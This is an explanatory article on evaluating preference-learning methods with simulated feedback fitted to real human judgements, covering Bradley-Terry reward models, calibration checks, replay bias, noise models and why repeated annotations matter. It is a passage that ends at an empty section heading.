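# Semi-synthetic evaluation of preference-learning methods: what simulated feedback on real data can and cannot show

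## What is semi-synthetic evaluation, and why is the feedback simulated?

Semi-synthetic evaluation tests methods that learn what people prefer. The test items, such as prompts, articles or summaries, are real, but the feedback on them comes from a model that researchers have fitted to real human judgements. This model, called the feedback simulator, replaces the person who would otherwise read two texts and pick the better one. The approach is common in research on language models and recommender systems, where a single experiment can require hundreds of thousands of judgements, many of them about texts that nobody has yet read.

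The term is also used in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a treatment. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) describes how researchers in that field add an artificial treatment and outcome to real background data on people or documents. They do this because the true effect of a real treatment is usually unknown, so they can't check whether a method has found it. Preference learning has a similar problem, since nobody can look up how much a reader likes a summary.

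### A case: choosing which summaries to compare

Suppose a team wants a model that predicts which of two summaries of a Reddit post readers will prefer. People can supply comparisons, but each one takes time, so the team wants to show them only the most useful pairs. Does the model learn faster from these pairs than from pairs drawn at random?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, studied this question using an existing collection of human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The training set held 92,858 comparisons, and the selection method could reveal the human answer to 4,096 of them. At each step, it drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one it estimated to be most informative. One of its estimates came from an ensemble, a set of models that start from different random values and train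 on different resamples of the data. The comparison on which the models' predictions differ most should be the most informative. Over five training runs, neither this rule nor two others did significantly better than random choice.

Elicitation, usually called active learning in machine learning, means choosing which questions to ask a person in order to learn their preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that the choice can include which people to ask as well as which pairs to show them, because annotators differ in reliability. Studies disagree about whether careful selection is better than random choice. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used a rule that also spreads the chosen prompts over dissimilar subjects. It needed 33% fewer labels than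 random choice on the same Reddit comparisons and 68% fewer on news articles. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reported consistent gains over existing methods, while the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) states the opposite conclusion. These studies differ in both their selection rules and the source of the answers.

### Preference data, reward models and win rates

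Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person chose. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that choices are collected because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

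A reward model gives each response a number meant to predict how much people like it. The usual bridge between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If summary A has a reward of 1.5 and summary B has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, so A should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

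Researchers can use the formula to fit a reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They can also use it to simulate a person. To do this, they use a finished reward model to compute the probability that a person would prefer each text in a new pair, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. They include this randomness because people judge text inconsistently. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%.

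Reward models exist mainly to improve language models. The online version of Lambert's text, the RLHF Book, divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the prompt and the response so far.

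A simpler way to use the reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulation framework for comparing training methods, sets n to 1,024 by default. Like most of the field, it measures success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response is preferred to that of a fixed reference model. A model that performs as well as the reference scores 50%.

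### The missing-answer problem

A stored dataset contains only the answers that certain people gave to certain questions, in the format they used. Suppose the Reddit collection records that one labeller preferred summary A to summary B. A method might learn more from comparing A with a third summary, C, but the collection may not include that comparison. A method may also need a second reader's opinion of A and B, or a score out of seven, when the collection has only the first labeller's choice.

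Researchers working on recommender systems faced this problem early. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses logs from Yahoo's front page and describes the data as "partial-label". The logs record whether a visitor clicked on the displayed article, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

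The gap is wider with language models because the learner writes new text during training. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a typical loop. The current model writes pairs of responses to a large batch of prompts, a scoring rule ranks the pairs by expected usefulness, an oracle labels the highest-ranked pairs, and the model trains on those labels before writing the next batch. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, ran a similar loop on the Reddit posts and on a question-answering dataset. In each round, the model generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 possible pairs, and the method picked 50 for labelling. None of the new responses appears in the original data, so none has a human label. Lin and colleagues therefore had a reward model, already trained on human preferences, label the pairs. They used the same reward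 model to score the finished language model.

Using only the old responses would avoid the problem but make the preference data less useful for training. Lambert stresses that preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing style. Lin and colleagues add that with a fixed set of responses, a model that improves has no better responses to learn from.

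### Four ways to get an answer

Researchers have four ways round the missing answers, and each makes a different part of the experiment artificial.

| Source of answers | Items | Answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human feedback | Real | Real, given on request | The participants resemble the people of interest |
| Replay of recorded pairs | Real | Real, from the archive | The archive is a fair sample of what the methods would ask |
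| Fully synthetic data | From a formula | From a formula | Both formulas resemble the world closely enough |
| Semi-synthetic evaluation | Real | From a model fitted to real answers | The fitted model predicts people's answers, including those about new texts |

Collecting fresh feedback requires the fewest assumptions, but it is slow and hard to repeat. Li and colleagues note that testing on live websites takes engineering work, risks annoying users with a bad method, and gives results that drift over time, so two teams who test the same method in different months may disagree. Some teams use both human answers and a simulation. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a study of how to express a person's inferred preferences in plain language, supplements its experiments on people with 50 synthetic participants. Each has known preferences and makes noisy choices according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

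Fully synthetic data lie at the other extreme. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) includes tests in which each "context" is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a formula turns it into a win, a loss or a tie. Researchers can then compute the true scores to any accuracy, in this case by averaging over a million fresh contexts. The weakness is that synthetic data leave out whatever the researcher did not think of. Keith and colleagues, using a phrase from earlier work, say that such data have no "unknown unknowns".

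Semi-synthetic evaluation keeps the irregularities of real texts while providing known preferences to check against. After replay showed no gain from active selection, Gleave and Irving fitted an oracle labeller to the entire set of human comparisons to find out why. The oracle gives an exact preference probability for every pair of summaries, which a single recorded choice cannot provide. They trained new ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle and checked whether the members disagreed most on the pairs where the ensemble was most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. The uncertainty estimates were therefore poor, which largely explains why selecting on them had not helped. Experiments that treat a "gold" reward model as the truth use the same construction.

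In practice, a single paper can span several of the table's categories. *PerSPL* (2026), which proposes a method for learning individual tastes from few labels, uses four benchmarks. One has synthetic responses and simulated users. Another has responses that people rated on several attributes, and simulated users who differ in how much weight they give to each. The other two, the Reddit summaries and the public chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, use real users' own choices. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) tests one method in a simple synthetic world, a more complex simulated one and an environment derived from real film ratings. It treats access to the user's true preferences as an advantage of the simulated settings. Keith and colleagues warn that when researchers choose real material, they may unintentionally pick features of the data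 that they know their method can recover.

### Why replay distorts the comparison

Replay seems the safest compromise, since every item and every answer in it is real. In the procedure that Li and colleagues proposed, the evaluator runs the method under test through an old log one visit at a time. When the method picks the same article that the site displayed, the evaluator keeps the visit and reveals whether the user clicked. Otherwise the evaluator discards the visit, and the method learns nothing from it. If the site chose uniformly at random among K articles, each visit is kept with probability 1/K, whatever the method does. The kept visits then have the same distribution as live traffic, so the estimate is unbiased. On average, T usable visits require KT logged ones, so a test of 10,000 visits with 20 articles needs a log of about 200,000.

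Preference data for text meet neither condition. Earlier teams chose the pairs for their own purposes, and there are so many possible responses that a newly written one will almost never match a recorded one. Researchers therefore use a looser form of replay, in which the method may choose only among pairs already in the archive. Melo and colleagues chose this approach to work with real human feedback "rather than relying on synthetic preference simulators".

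Restricting methods to pairs already in the archive hurts some more than others. Random choice loses little because it doesn't search for unusual pairs, but a method that is good at composing better questions can't ask them. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that their replay may underestimate active learning because new pairs of summaries might be more informative than any in the dataset.

Measuring the distortion requires a dataset with almost no gaps. In *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built one from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, then spent 15 days inserting the videos each user hadn't seen into that user's feed, until 99.6% of user-video pairs had a recorded reaction. They then hid part of the data, leaving between 10% and 90% visible, and compared eight recommenders that can either suggest videos or ask about a topic ("Would you like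 videos with the sports tag?"). A simulated user answered using only the visible data.

Hiding data at random changed the ranking of the eight methods when simulated users had several favourites, as real users do, but not when each was looking for a single video. The simulated user says yes to a topic if at least one visible favourite belongs to it, so when few favourites are visible, many sensible questions get a no and waste a turn. One method asked a question in 81.7% of its turns, against 66.5% for another. The first method needed more turns than the second when little data was visible, but fewer once more was visible. The sparse records had therefore made asking questions seem less effective than it was.

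Selective records can also make a method look better than it is. When the visible data favoured widely liked videos, a simple recommender that always suggests such videos did well, but it did worse as the rest of the data became visible. Replay can therefore underestimate or overestimate a method, depending on how the records were collected.

Gao and colleagues then filled the gaps with estimated answers and ran the comparison again. This brought the rankings closer to the truth only in some cases. Semi-synthetic evaluation fills gaps in a similar way, so it may have the same problem. However, the estimates here came from a fairly simple statistical model of viewing habits, so they provide little evidence about how well a large language model can predict choices between texts.

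### What the labels cost

Much of the appeal of simulation is that it saves money and time. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. Lambert puts the cost of a serious collection effort at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a smaller contract at about $500,000. In AlpacaFarm, simulated labels cost $6 per thousand, while labels from crowdworkers cost roughly fifty times as much. A fitted reward model requires only the computing time to run it. The drawback is bias. Lambert's rule of thumb, in the chapter on synthetic data published by Manning, is that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, and synthetic data are the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias.

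Simulation becomes hard to avoid in large experiments. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, compared four ways of training a nine-billion-parameter language model, using up to 200,000 real prompts and one simulated choice per prompt. If each choice took a person five minutes, a single full run would occupy one person for about eight years, and the team arrived at its four algorithms by trial and error over many runs. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It produced choices by the weighted coin toss described above. It also supplied the win rates, which were average probabilities over 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

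The best algorithm, which directs its questions to where its reward model is uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional method that had used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues made the simulator larger and more complex than the models under test so that the results would be more likely to carry over to people, but every choice was still simulated. For a result like this, separate evidence is needed to show that one method would still beat the other when people give the feedback, and that the margin, here a factor of ten, would hold.

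## How is a feedback simulator built from a real text dataset?

Researchers build a feedback simulator once from the answers in an existing dataset and use it throughout the test. Most simulators consist of a reward model and a rule that turns rewards into answers. The steps below use the Reddit summaries as an example.

1. Split the data by item and by person. All comparisons between summaries of one post go into the same part, because otherwise the model could do well on held-out data by memorising posts. Researchers also set aside every answer from some of the labellers, to see how well the model predicts people who contributed nothing to it.
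2. Fit a model of the answers. For a reward model r, training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression on reward differences.
3. Check the model's calibration on held-out answers. When it gives a summary a 70% chance of winning, people should choose that summary about 70% of the time.
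4. Freeze the model. Every learner then faces the same simulated people, so changes in the simulator cannot explain a difference between learners.
5. Draw an answer whenever the learner asks, usually at random from the fitted probabilities.
6. Score the learner against the simulator's underlying reward or against held-out human answers. The underlying reward is exact and covers newly written text, but a learner then gets credit for copying the simulator's mistakes. Human answers avoid this problem, but they are noisy and exist only for old pairs.

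### Why held-out accuracy is a weak test

Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher reward. A simulator also needs the right preference probabilities, because it draws its answers from them. Accuracy doesn't measure these probabilities, since it depends only on which reward is higher. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave accuracy unchanged, but a response that used to win 73% of the time would now win almost always.

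The table below compares two invented simulators on 1,000 held-out comparisons. Both favour the same response in every pair.

| Held-out comparisons | People who chose the favoured response | Probability from simulator X | Probability from simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 clear | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 moderate | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 300 close | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 73.5% | 73.5% | 95.1% |

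Both simulators have an accuracy of 73.5%, but Y is badly overconfident. Suppose a learner asks about one close pair repeatedly and takes the majority answer. To be right 95% of the time, it would need about 270 answers from people but only three from Y. A test with Y would therefore make the learner look far more efficient than it would be with people. Dividing all of Y's rewards by one number wouldn't fully fix this, because Y exaggerates the reward difference about twofold in clear pairs and elevenfold in close ones.

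Two common measures do reveal the problem. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares across bins of predictions, weighted by bin size. It is 0 for X and 21.6 percentage points for Y. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose the favoured response and 0 otherwise. It is 0.173 for X and 0.232 for Y (lower is better). *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports both measures for reward models in control tasks, using ten bins.

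A simulator's calibration also has to be tested against how often people choose each response. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examines the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which each prompt has four responses and one is correct. This tests whether a model's confidence matches how often it finds the correct response, but people may disagree or prefer a wrong answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) comes closer to testing a match with people's choices. It groups test comparisons by how far the annotators agreed, then plots the reward model's probabilities for each group. A good simulator should give a probability near 50% where annotators split evenly.

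A simulator that gives ratings instead of comparisons needs a further check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry reward has no meaning as a probability, because only differences between rewards affect the fit. *PerSPL* illustrates the consequence with two prompts. For the first, the chosen response scores 101 and the rejected one 100, and for the second, the scores are 1 and 0. The model gets both comparisons right, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores 99 points more than the chosen response to the second. If a simulator turned these scores directly into star ratings, it would give a bad answer a high rating and a good answer a low one. To address this, PerSPL pushes the average score of each pair towards zero during training, then fits a rising curve for each user that converts scores into probabilities.

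### Five kinds of simulator

#### Reward models trained on comparisons

The most direct option is a reward model trained on people's comparisons, since the simulated answers then have the same form as the real ones. Gleave and Irving used one as their oracle labeller, and Asghari and colleagues used one based on Gemini. Such a model can score any text, including text the learner has just written, but it usually gives each text a single reward regardless of the reader.

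#### Simulated users with different weights

If a dataset includes ratings of each response on several attributes, researchers can create many simulated users who weight those attributes differently. HelpSteer2 contains about 7,000 prompt-response pairs that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. PerSPL creates each user by drawing five weights that add up to one. A response's reward is the weighted sum of its ratings, and the user always prefers the response with the higher reward.

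Suppose response A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, while response B scores 3 for both. A user who puts a weight of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on verbosity gives A a reward of 3.4 and B a reward of 3.0, and picks A. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives A a reward of 1.9 and B a reward of 3.0, and picks B.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how evenly they are spread. At low values, almost all the weight falls on one attribute. PersonalLLM, another benchmark in PerSPL, applies the same method to the scores of ten reward models instead of human ratings. With the parameter at its lowest value there, 0.001, nearly every simulated user's preferences depend on just one of the ten models, so 100 users have only about ten different sets of preferences.

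PerSPL's two benchmarks with real users help separate the realism of the responses from the realism of the users. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons for users who took part in training. VPL, an earlier method, infers a hidden description of each user from their answers.

| Benchmark | Source of scores or choices | Users | Shared reward model | VPL | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
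| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 100 simulated | 88.8% | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 50 simulated | 63.0% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Human comparisons | 20 real | 63.2% | 57.0% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human comparisons | 19 real | 80.3% | 64.9% | 83.0% |

PerSPL does best on all four benchmarks. VPL roughly matches the shared reward model on PersonalLLM but does worse than it on the other three. VPL and the shared reward model rank in the same order on HelpSteer2 as on the real-user benchmarks, even though HelpSteer2's users are simulated. This suggests that human ratings matter more here than real users, but the evidence is thin because VPL runs on an older and smaller language model than the other methods.

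PerSPL describes only PersonalLLM's responses as synthetic, but language models also wrote the responses in Chatbot Arena. The two benchmarks with simulated users differ mainly in who scored the responses.

#### Hand-set preferences on real text

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses real Reddit comments and simulated readers. It describes each comment by eleven numbers: five from classifiers for qualities such as irony and offensiveness, five readability scores, and one for relevance to the original post. A simulated reader's reward for a comment is a weighted sum of these numbers. The paper uses 50 randomly drawn sets of weights to represent different views of good writing.

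The simulated reader chooses between two comments on the same post using the Boltzmann model:

P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added consistency setting, β. At β = 0 the reader chooses at random, and at very high values the reader always picks the comment with the higher reward. Ellis and colleagues tuned β so that about 95% of answers agreed with the reward.

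One experiment tested whether a reward learned from comments on r/askvet, a forum for veterinary questions, would also work on r/askphilosophy. The standard selection rule picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward weights most. The new rule picks questions to bring the remaining plausible rewards into agreement about the texts of interest, here the philosophy comments. Both versions of the new rule tested on these comments beat the standard one.

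The real comments make this a better test than random numbers would, because they preserve how features such as readability scores vary together in actual writing. But the experiment contains no information about what real readers like. The simulated readers are also very consistent. Two independent answers from the same simulated reader to the same question would match at least 90% of the time on average, well above the range that Melo and colleagues gave for human labellers. This makes 95% look high, although the figures are not directly comparable because some human disagreement reflects different tastes.

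#### Choices and response times

A simulator can also reproduce how long people take to answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews theory and evidence that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at random but drifts towards the preferred option. The person decides when the evidence reaches a barrier on either side. If v is the drift and b the distance to each barrier, the probability of choosing the preferred option is

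P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)),

and the average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv). As Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry if the researcher ignores the times.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) fits a version of this model to each participant in three studies of food choices, with 42, 31 and 39 people. Each fit estimates the participant's preferences, their barrier and the time they spend on things other than deciding, such as pressing a key. The fitted model then generates choices and response times for learners that must find the participant's favourite option within a time limit. Each learner ran 300 times per participant. The same learner consistently did better with choices and response times than with choices alone.

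The formulas show why decision times can help. With a barrier of 1.437, the average in one of the three studies, doubling the drift from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing the preferred option from 94.7% to 99.7%. That change is hard to detect from a few choices, but the average decision time also falls, from 1.28 to 0.71 seconds.

This approach is not yet available for most text data because, as Echenique and colleagues note, standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. Reading two long responses also takes much longer than looking at two snacks, which could hide half-second differences in response time.

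#### Prompted language models

Another option is to ask a language model which of two texts is better. AlpacaFarm, for example, uses a pool of such simulated annotators. This skips the second step, fitting a model to the dataset, so by a strict definition the test is not semi-synthetic. The calibration check is even more important here because nothing in the construction ties the model's probabilities to people's choices. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a learner that treats a language model's answers as human ones may learn a reward that differs from what people want.

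### Fixed or random answers

PerSPL's simulated users for HelpSteer2 always choose the response with the higher reward. A simulator that samples from the Bradley-Terry formula sometimes chooses the other one. If response A's reward is 0.1 higher than response B's, PerSPL's users pick A every time, while the sampling simulator picks A 52.5% of the time.

Fixed answers therefore favour learners that look for close comparisons, because the learner gets a reliable answer even when the two options differ only slightly. With sampled answers, the response to a close comparison is nearly random, and the learner may do better to ask about something else. A test with fixed answers can make active selection look more useful than it would be with people.

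Fixed answers also don't show how strong a preference is. If the simulator samples many answers and A beats B in 73% of them, the learner can work out that the reward difference is about 1. If the answer is fixed and A always wins, the difference could be any positive number. When learners can repeat a question, the researcher must decide whether the simulator draws a new answer or returns the old one.

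### Setting the noise level

Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model sets the noise level, because larger reward differences mean more consistent answers. With only one answer per question, though, the researcher can't tell how much of the inconsistency is noise. In other simulators, the researcher has to choose the noise level and which answers it affects.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, note that an influential early study of learning from human feedback assumed that people give the wrong label 10% of the time. This makes mistakes as likely on obvious comparisons as on close ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, by contrast, a simulated person picks the lower-reward response about 5% of the time when the rewards differ by 3 and about 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Metz and colleagues, who worked on simulated robots and driving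 tasks, add noise to the rewards before comparing them, so close comparisons flip most often. They call for studies with people to find realistic noise values.

The choice of error rate can change which method performs better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares Bradley-Terry reward models with ones trained as ordinary classifiers. The Bradley-Terry models do better when the labels are accurate, but the classifiers handle higher error rates better, so a test at only one error rate could favor either method.

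PerSPL tests several noise levels by flipping a random share of the HelpSteer2 labels. Its lead over the strongest competing method grows from about one percentage point with no flipping to 5.07 points with 40% of labels flipped and 6.69 points with 50% flipped. Flipping half the labels at random removes all information about what the user prefers, so better learning from those labels cannot explain the 6.69-point lead. It must have another cause, such as how far each method moves from its starting point when it trains on pure noise.

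### Ties, lapses and position effects

The Bradley-Terry formula always produces a winner, but people may see no difference between two options. Metz and colleagues drop pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which removes the hardest comparisons from the test. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) keeps close pairs and has the simulated person call them equal when the difference is below a threshold. Real people are unlikely to switch so sharply from "equal" to a definite choice.

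A better approach is to fit the probability of a tie to the data. Awadelkarim and Ugander (2024) did something similar for ranking length in *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders*, using school applications and ranked ballots from San Francisco, where people can rank as many or as few options as they like. Earlier simulations had generated complete rankings and cut them off at a fixed length, or had copied the lengths from real data. Awadelkarim and Ugander fitted models of both order and length, and those that modelled length explicitly produced synthetic data with realistic lengths. A text simulator could similarly treat "no preference" as an answer with its own fitted probability.

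A lapse is an answer that has nothing to do with the texts, for example because the person wasn't paying attention. If this happens with probability λ and the person then picks at random, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = (1 − λ) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + λ/2.

With λ = 0.1, even a far better response wins only 95% of the time. Cleaning the data can remove inattentive answers before the simulator is fitted. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* excludes answers given in under 200 milliseconds, along with extremely slow ones, from one of its three datasets. The simulator therefore imitates people who pay attention, although the paper acknowledges that attention varies among crowdworkers.

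Random slips also don't reproduce systematic mistakes. In *From Weights to Words*, participants choose between actions in moral dilemmas and then correct statements about their own preferences. The simulated participants pick a neighbouring category by mistake 10% of the time. In the simulation, the corrections improved prediction by 5.7 percentage points. With real people and the same settings, the gain was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. One explanation the paper considers is that real people consistently overstate or understate some preferences.

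People may also favour whichever text comes first. A simulator can include this by adding a constant to the reward difference when A comes first. Fitting the constant requires a record of the original order, which some datasets don't include. For example, the code for *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* always stores the preferred item second. Researchers can test a prompted language model for position effects by asking about each pair in both orders. *From Weights to Words* does this with the language model that scores its texts, and keeps only the judgements that agree. This removes answers that depend on position, but it probably also discards many close comparisons.

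### One reward or one per person

Pooling everyone's answers into one reward can misrepresent the group. Suppose 70% of readers slightly prefer summary A, with a reward difference of 1, and 30% strongly prefer summary B, with a difference of 3. The larger group chooses A 73% of the time, and the smaller group about 5%. Overall, A wins 53% of comparisons, so a shared reward model will rate A higher. But the average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B.

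Echenique and colleagues explain that collecting more choices does not solve this, because even with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a mixed population converges on a ranking based on how often each option wins, not on how much people like it on average. Whether this is a fault depends on what the simulator is for. A simulator with a shared reward can still give the right overall share of votes for A, but it gives every reader the same 53% chance of choosing A, so it cannot test whether a method learns individual tastes.

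Fitting a separate reward for each person avoids this but needs enough answers from each one. In the Chatbot Arena data, PerSPL found only 38 users with at least 25 comparisons available for training. Simulating users with weighted attributes avoids the shortage but requires assuming that real tastes are distributed the way the researcher chose.

### Text unlike the fitting data

A simulator's calibration holds only for the mix of comparisons used to check it. Suppose a simulator gives the favoured summary a 70% chance of being chosen in each of 200 held-out comparisons. People choose that summary 80% of the time in the 100 comparisons between short summaries, and 60% of the time in the 100 between long ones. The average is 70%, so the simulator passes the check. But if a learner asks only about long summaries, the simulator's answers will be more consistent than people's.

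*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* makes the same point about language models used as judges, which may be calibrated on a reference set of questions but not on the questions a learner selects. The risk is greatest for methods that search for unusual or uncertain cases, which are often the methods being tested. New text that a learner writes during training adds to the problem.

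Simulated experiments can measure how well a learner handles unfamiliar text, but not whether the simulator labels that text correctly. In one PerSPL experiment, the method trained on a small set of labelled comparisons and a large pool of unlabelled responses. Accuracy improved by 3.21 percentage points when the pool came from the same language models as the labelled responses, but by only 0.66 points when it came entirely from two other models. The simulated users' reward models defined the correct answer throughout, even for text from the new models, so the experiment can't show whether real people would have agreed with them.

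## Why must the same item be judged several times, independently?

A simulator can pass the calibration checks described above and still mislead researchers about any learner that queries the same item more than once, because most preference datasets hold only one answer per item. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a single annotator per pair as the convention and several as the gold standard, but too expensive to add to existing datasets. One answer per item shows how people respond on average, but not how much the probability of a given response varies between items, which determines how much a learner gains from a second answer.

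### What one answer per item leaves open

Suppose an expert has marked the better summary in each of many pairs, and one reader judges each pair. Let z be 1 if the reader picks the marked summary and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen reader picks the marked summary, which may differ from pair to pair. The average of z across pairs then estimates the average of p, because E[z] = E[p].

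The spread of the answers adds no information. Since z is either 0 or 1, its variance is always E[z](1 − E[z]), and this total has two parts:

E[z](1 − E[z]) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

Var(p) measures real variation between pairs, and E[p(1 − p)] measures randomness in the answers to each pair. With only one answer per pair, we can estimate the sum of these two terms but not each term separately.

Now suppose a second reader judges each pair without knowing the first answer. Both readers pick the marked summary with probability p², so E[z1z2] = E[p²], and therefore

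Var(p) = E[z1z2] − E[z]².

The table applies this to two invented worlds that look identical to anyone with single answers.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a reader picks the marked summary | 0.75 for every pair | 1 for half the pairs, 0.5 for the rest |
| Single answers that match the expert | 75% | 75% |
| E[z1z2] | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| Var(p) | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Two answers to the same pair agree | 62.5% | 75% |
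| Majority of three answers matches the expert | 84.4% | 75% |

Extra answers help on every pair in world A because each one carries some information. They don't help in world B, where readers already agree on half the pairs and a majority vote on the other half is still random.

A simulator that gives the marked summary a 75% chance in every pair is calibrated in both worlds. But if world B is the true one, a test with this simulator will show a gain of 9.4 percentage points for a learner that asks three readers, when there is no real gain. The test will also give misleading results for rules about when to stop asking. After two readers have disagreed, a third matches the expert 75% of the time in world A but only 50% of the time in world B. A learner that abandons contested pairs therefore wastes information in world A but saves money in world B.

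Two answers per item are enough to estimate the variance of p but not its full distribution. The accuracy of a three-way majority is 3E[p²] − 2E[p³], so it also depends on the average of p³. In a hypothetical world C, readers pick the marked summary with probability 5/6 in nine pairs out of ten and never pick it in the tenth. World C matches world B on single answers (75%) and on agreement between two answers (75%), but a majority of three matches the expert 83.3% of the time. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use the general rule that d independent answers per item reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d.

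Repeating a subset of the items is enough to estimate the average level of agreement. With 400 pairs judged twice, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish world A from world B. Estimating p for each pair takes far more answers.

### What a model can borrow from similar items

A reward model fitted to one answer per pair still gives different probabilities to different pairs, because it pools similar pairs. Suppose that in world B the unanimous pairs all come from short posts and the coin-toss pairs all come from long ones. A model that accounts for post length will estimate that readers match the expert every time on short posts and half the time on long ones, even though no pair has a second answer.

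More generally, we can write p = f(x) + u, where x is whatever the model can detect about a pair, f(x) is the average probability among pairs with the same x, and u is the remainder. With one answer per pair, we can estimate f given enough pairs, but not the variance of u. Treating the model's fitted probability as the true one therefore means assuming that u is zero, which those answers can't test. If the difference between the easy and hard pairs depends on something the model can't detect, such as a factual error in one summary, the model will predict 75% for both.

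*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes the same ambiguity with coins. A model may predict 50% heads because the coin is fair, or because the coin is biased in a direction the model can't determine. The prediction is calibrated either way. Two tosses can distinguish these cases, because they match half the time if the coin is fair and nearly always if it is heavily biased. The paper therefore trains models on pairs of answers to the same input. Paired answers allow a stricter test, called second-order calibration, which a model passes only if it correctly estimates how far the true probabilities spread around its predictions. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also requires two answers per item, but *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) notes that the vast majority of datasets have only one.

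The choice of formula adds further assumptions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if summary A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. This gives a probability for a comparison nobody has made, but it's reliable only if one number per summary explains every choice. Models can similarly combine information from different people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reviews models that give each annotator a separate value of the consistency setting β. A few answers per annotator can then be enough if the annotator is equally consistent on all kinds of prompts. The survey points out that this is often false, since the same person can be reliable on some subjects and careless on others.

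### Wavering readers and divided readers

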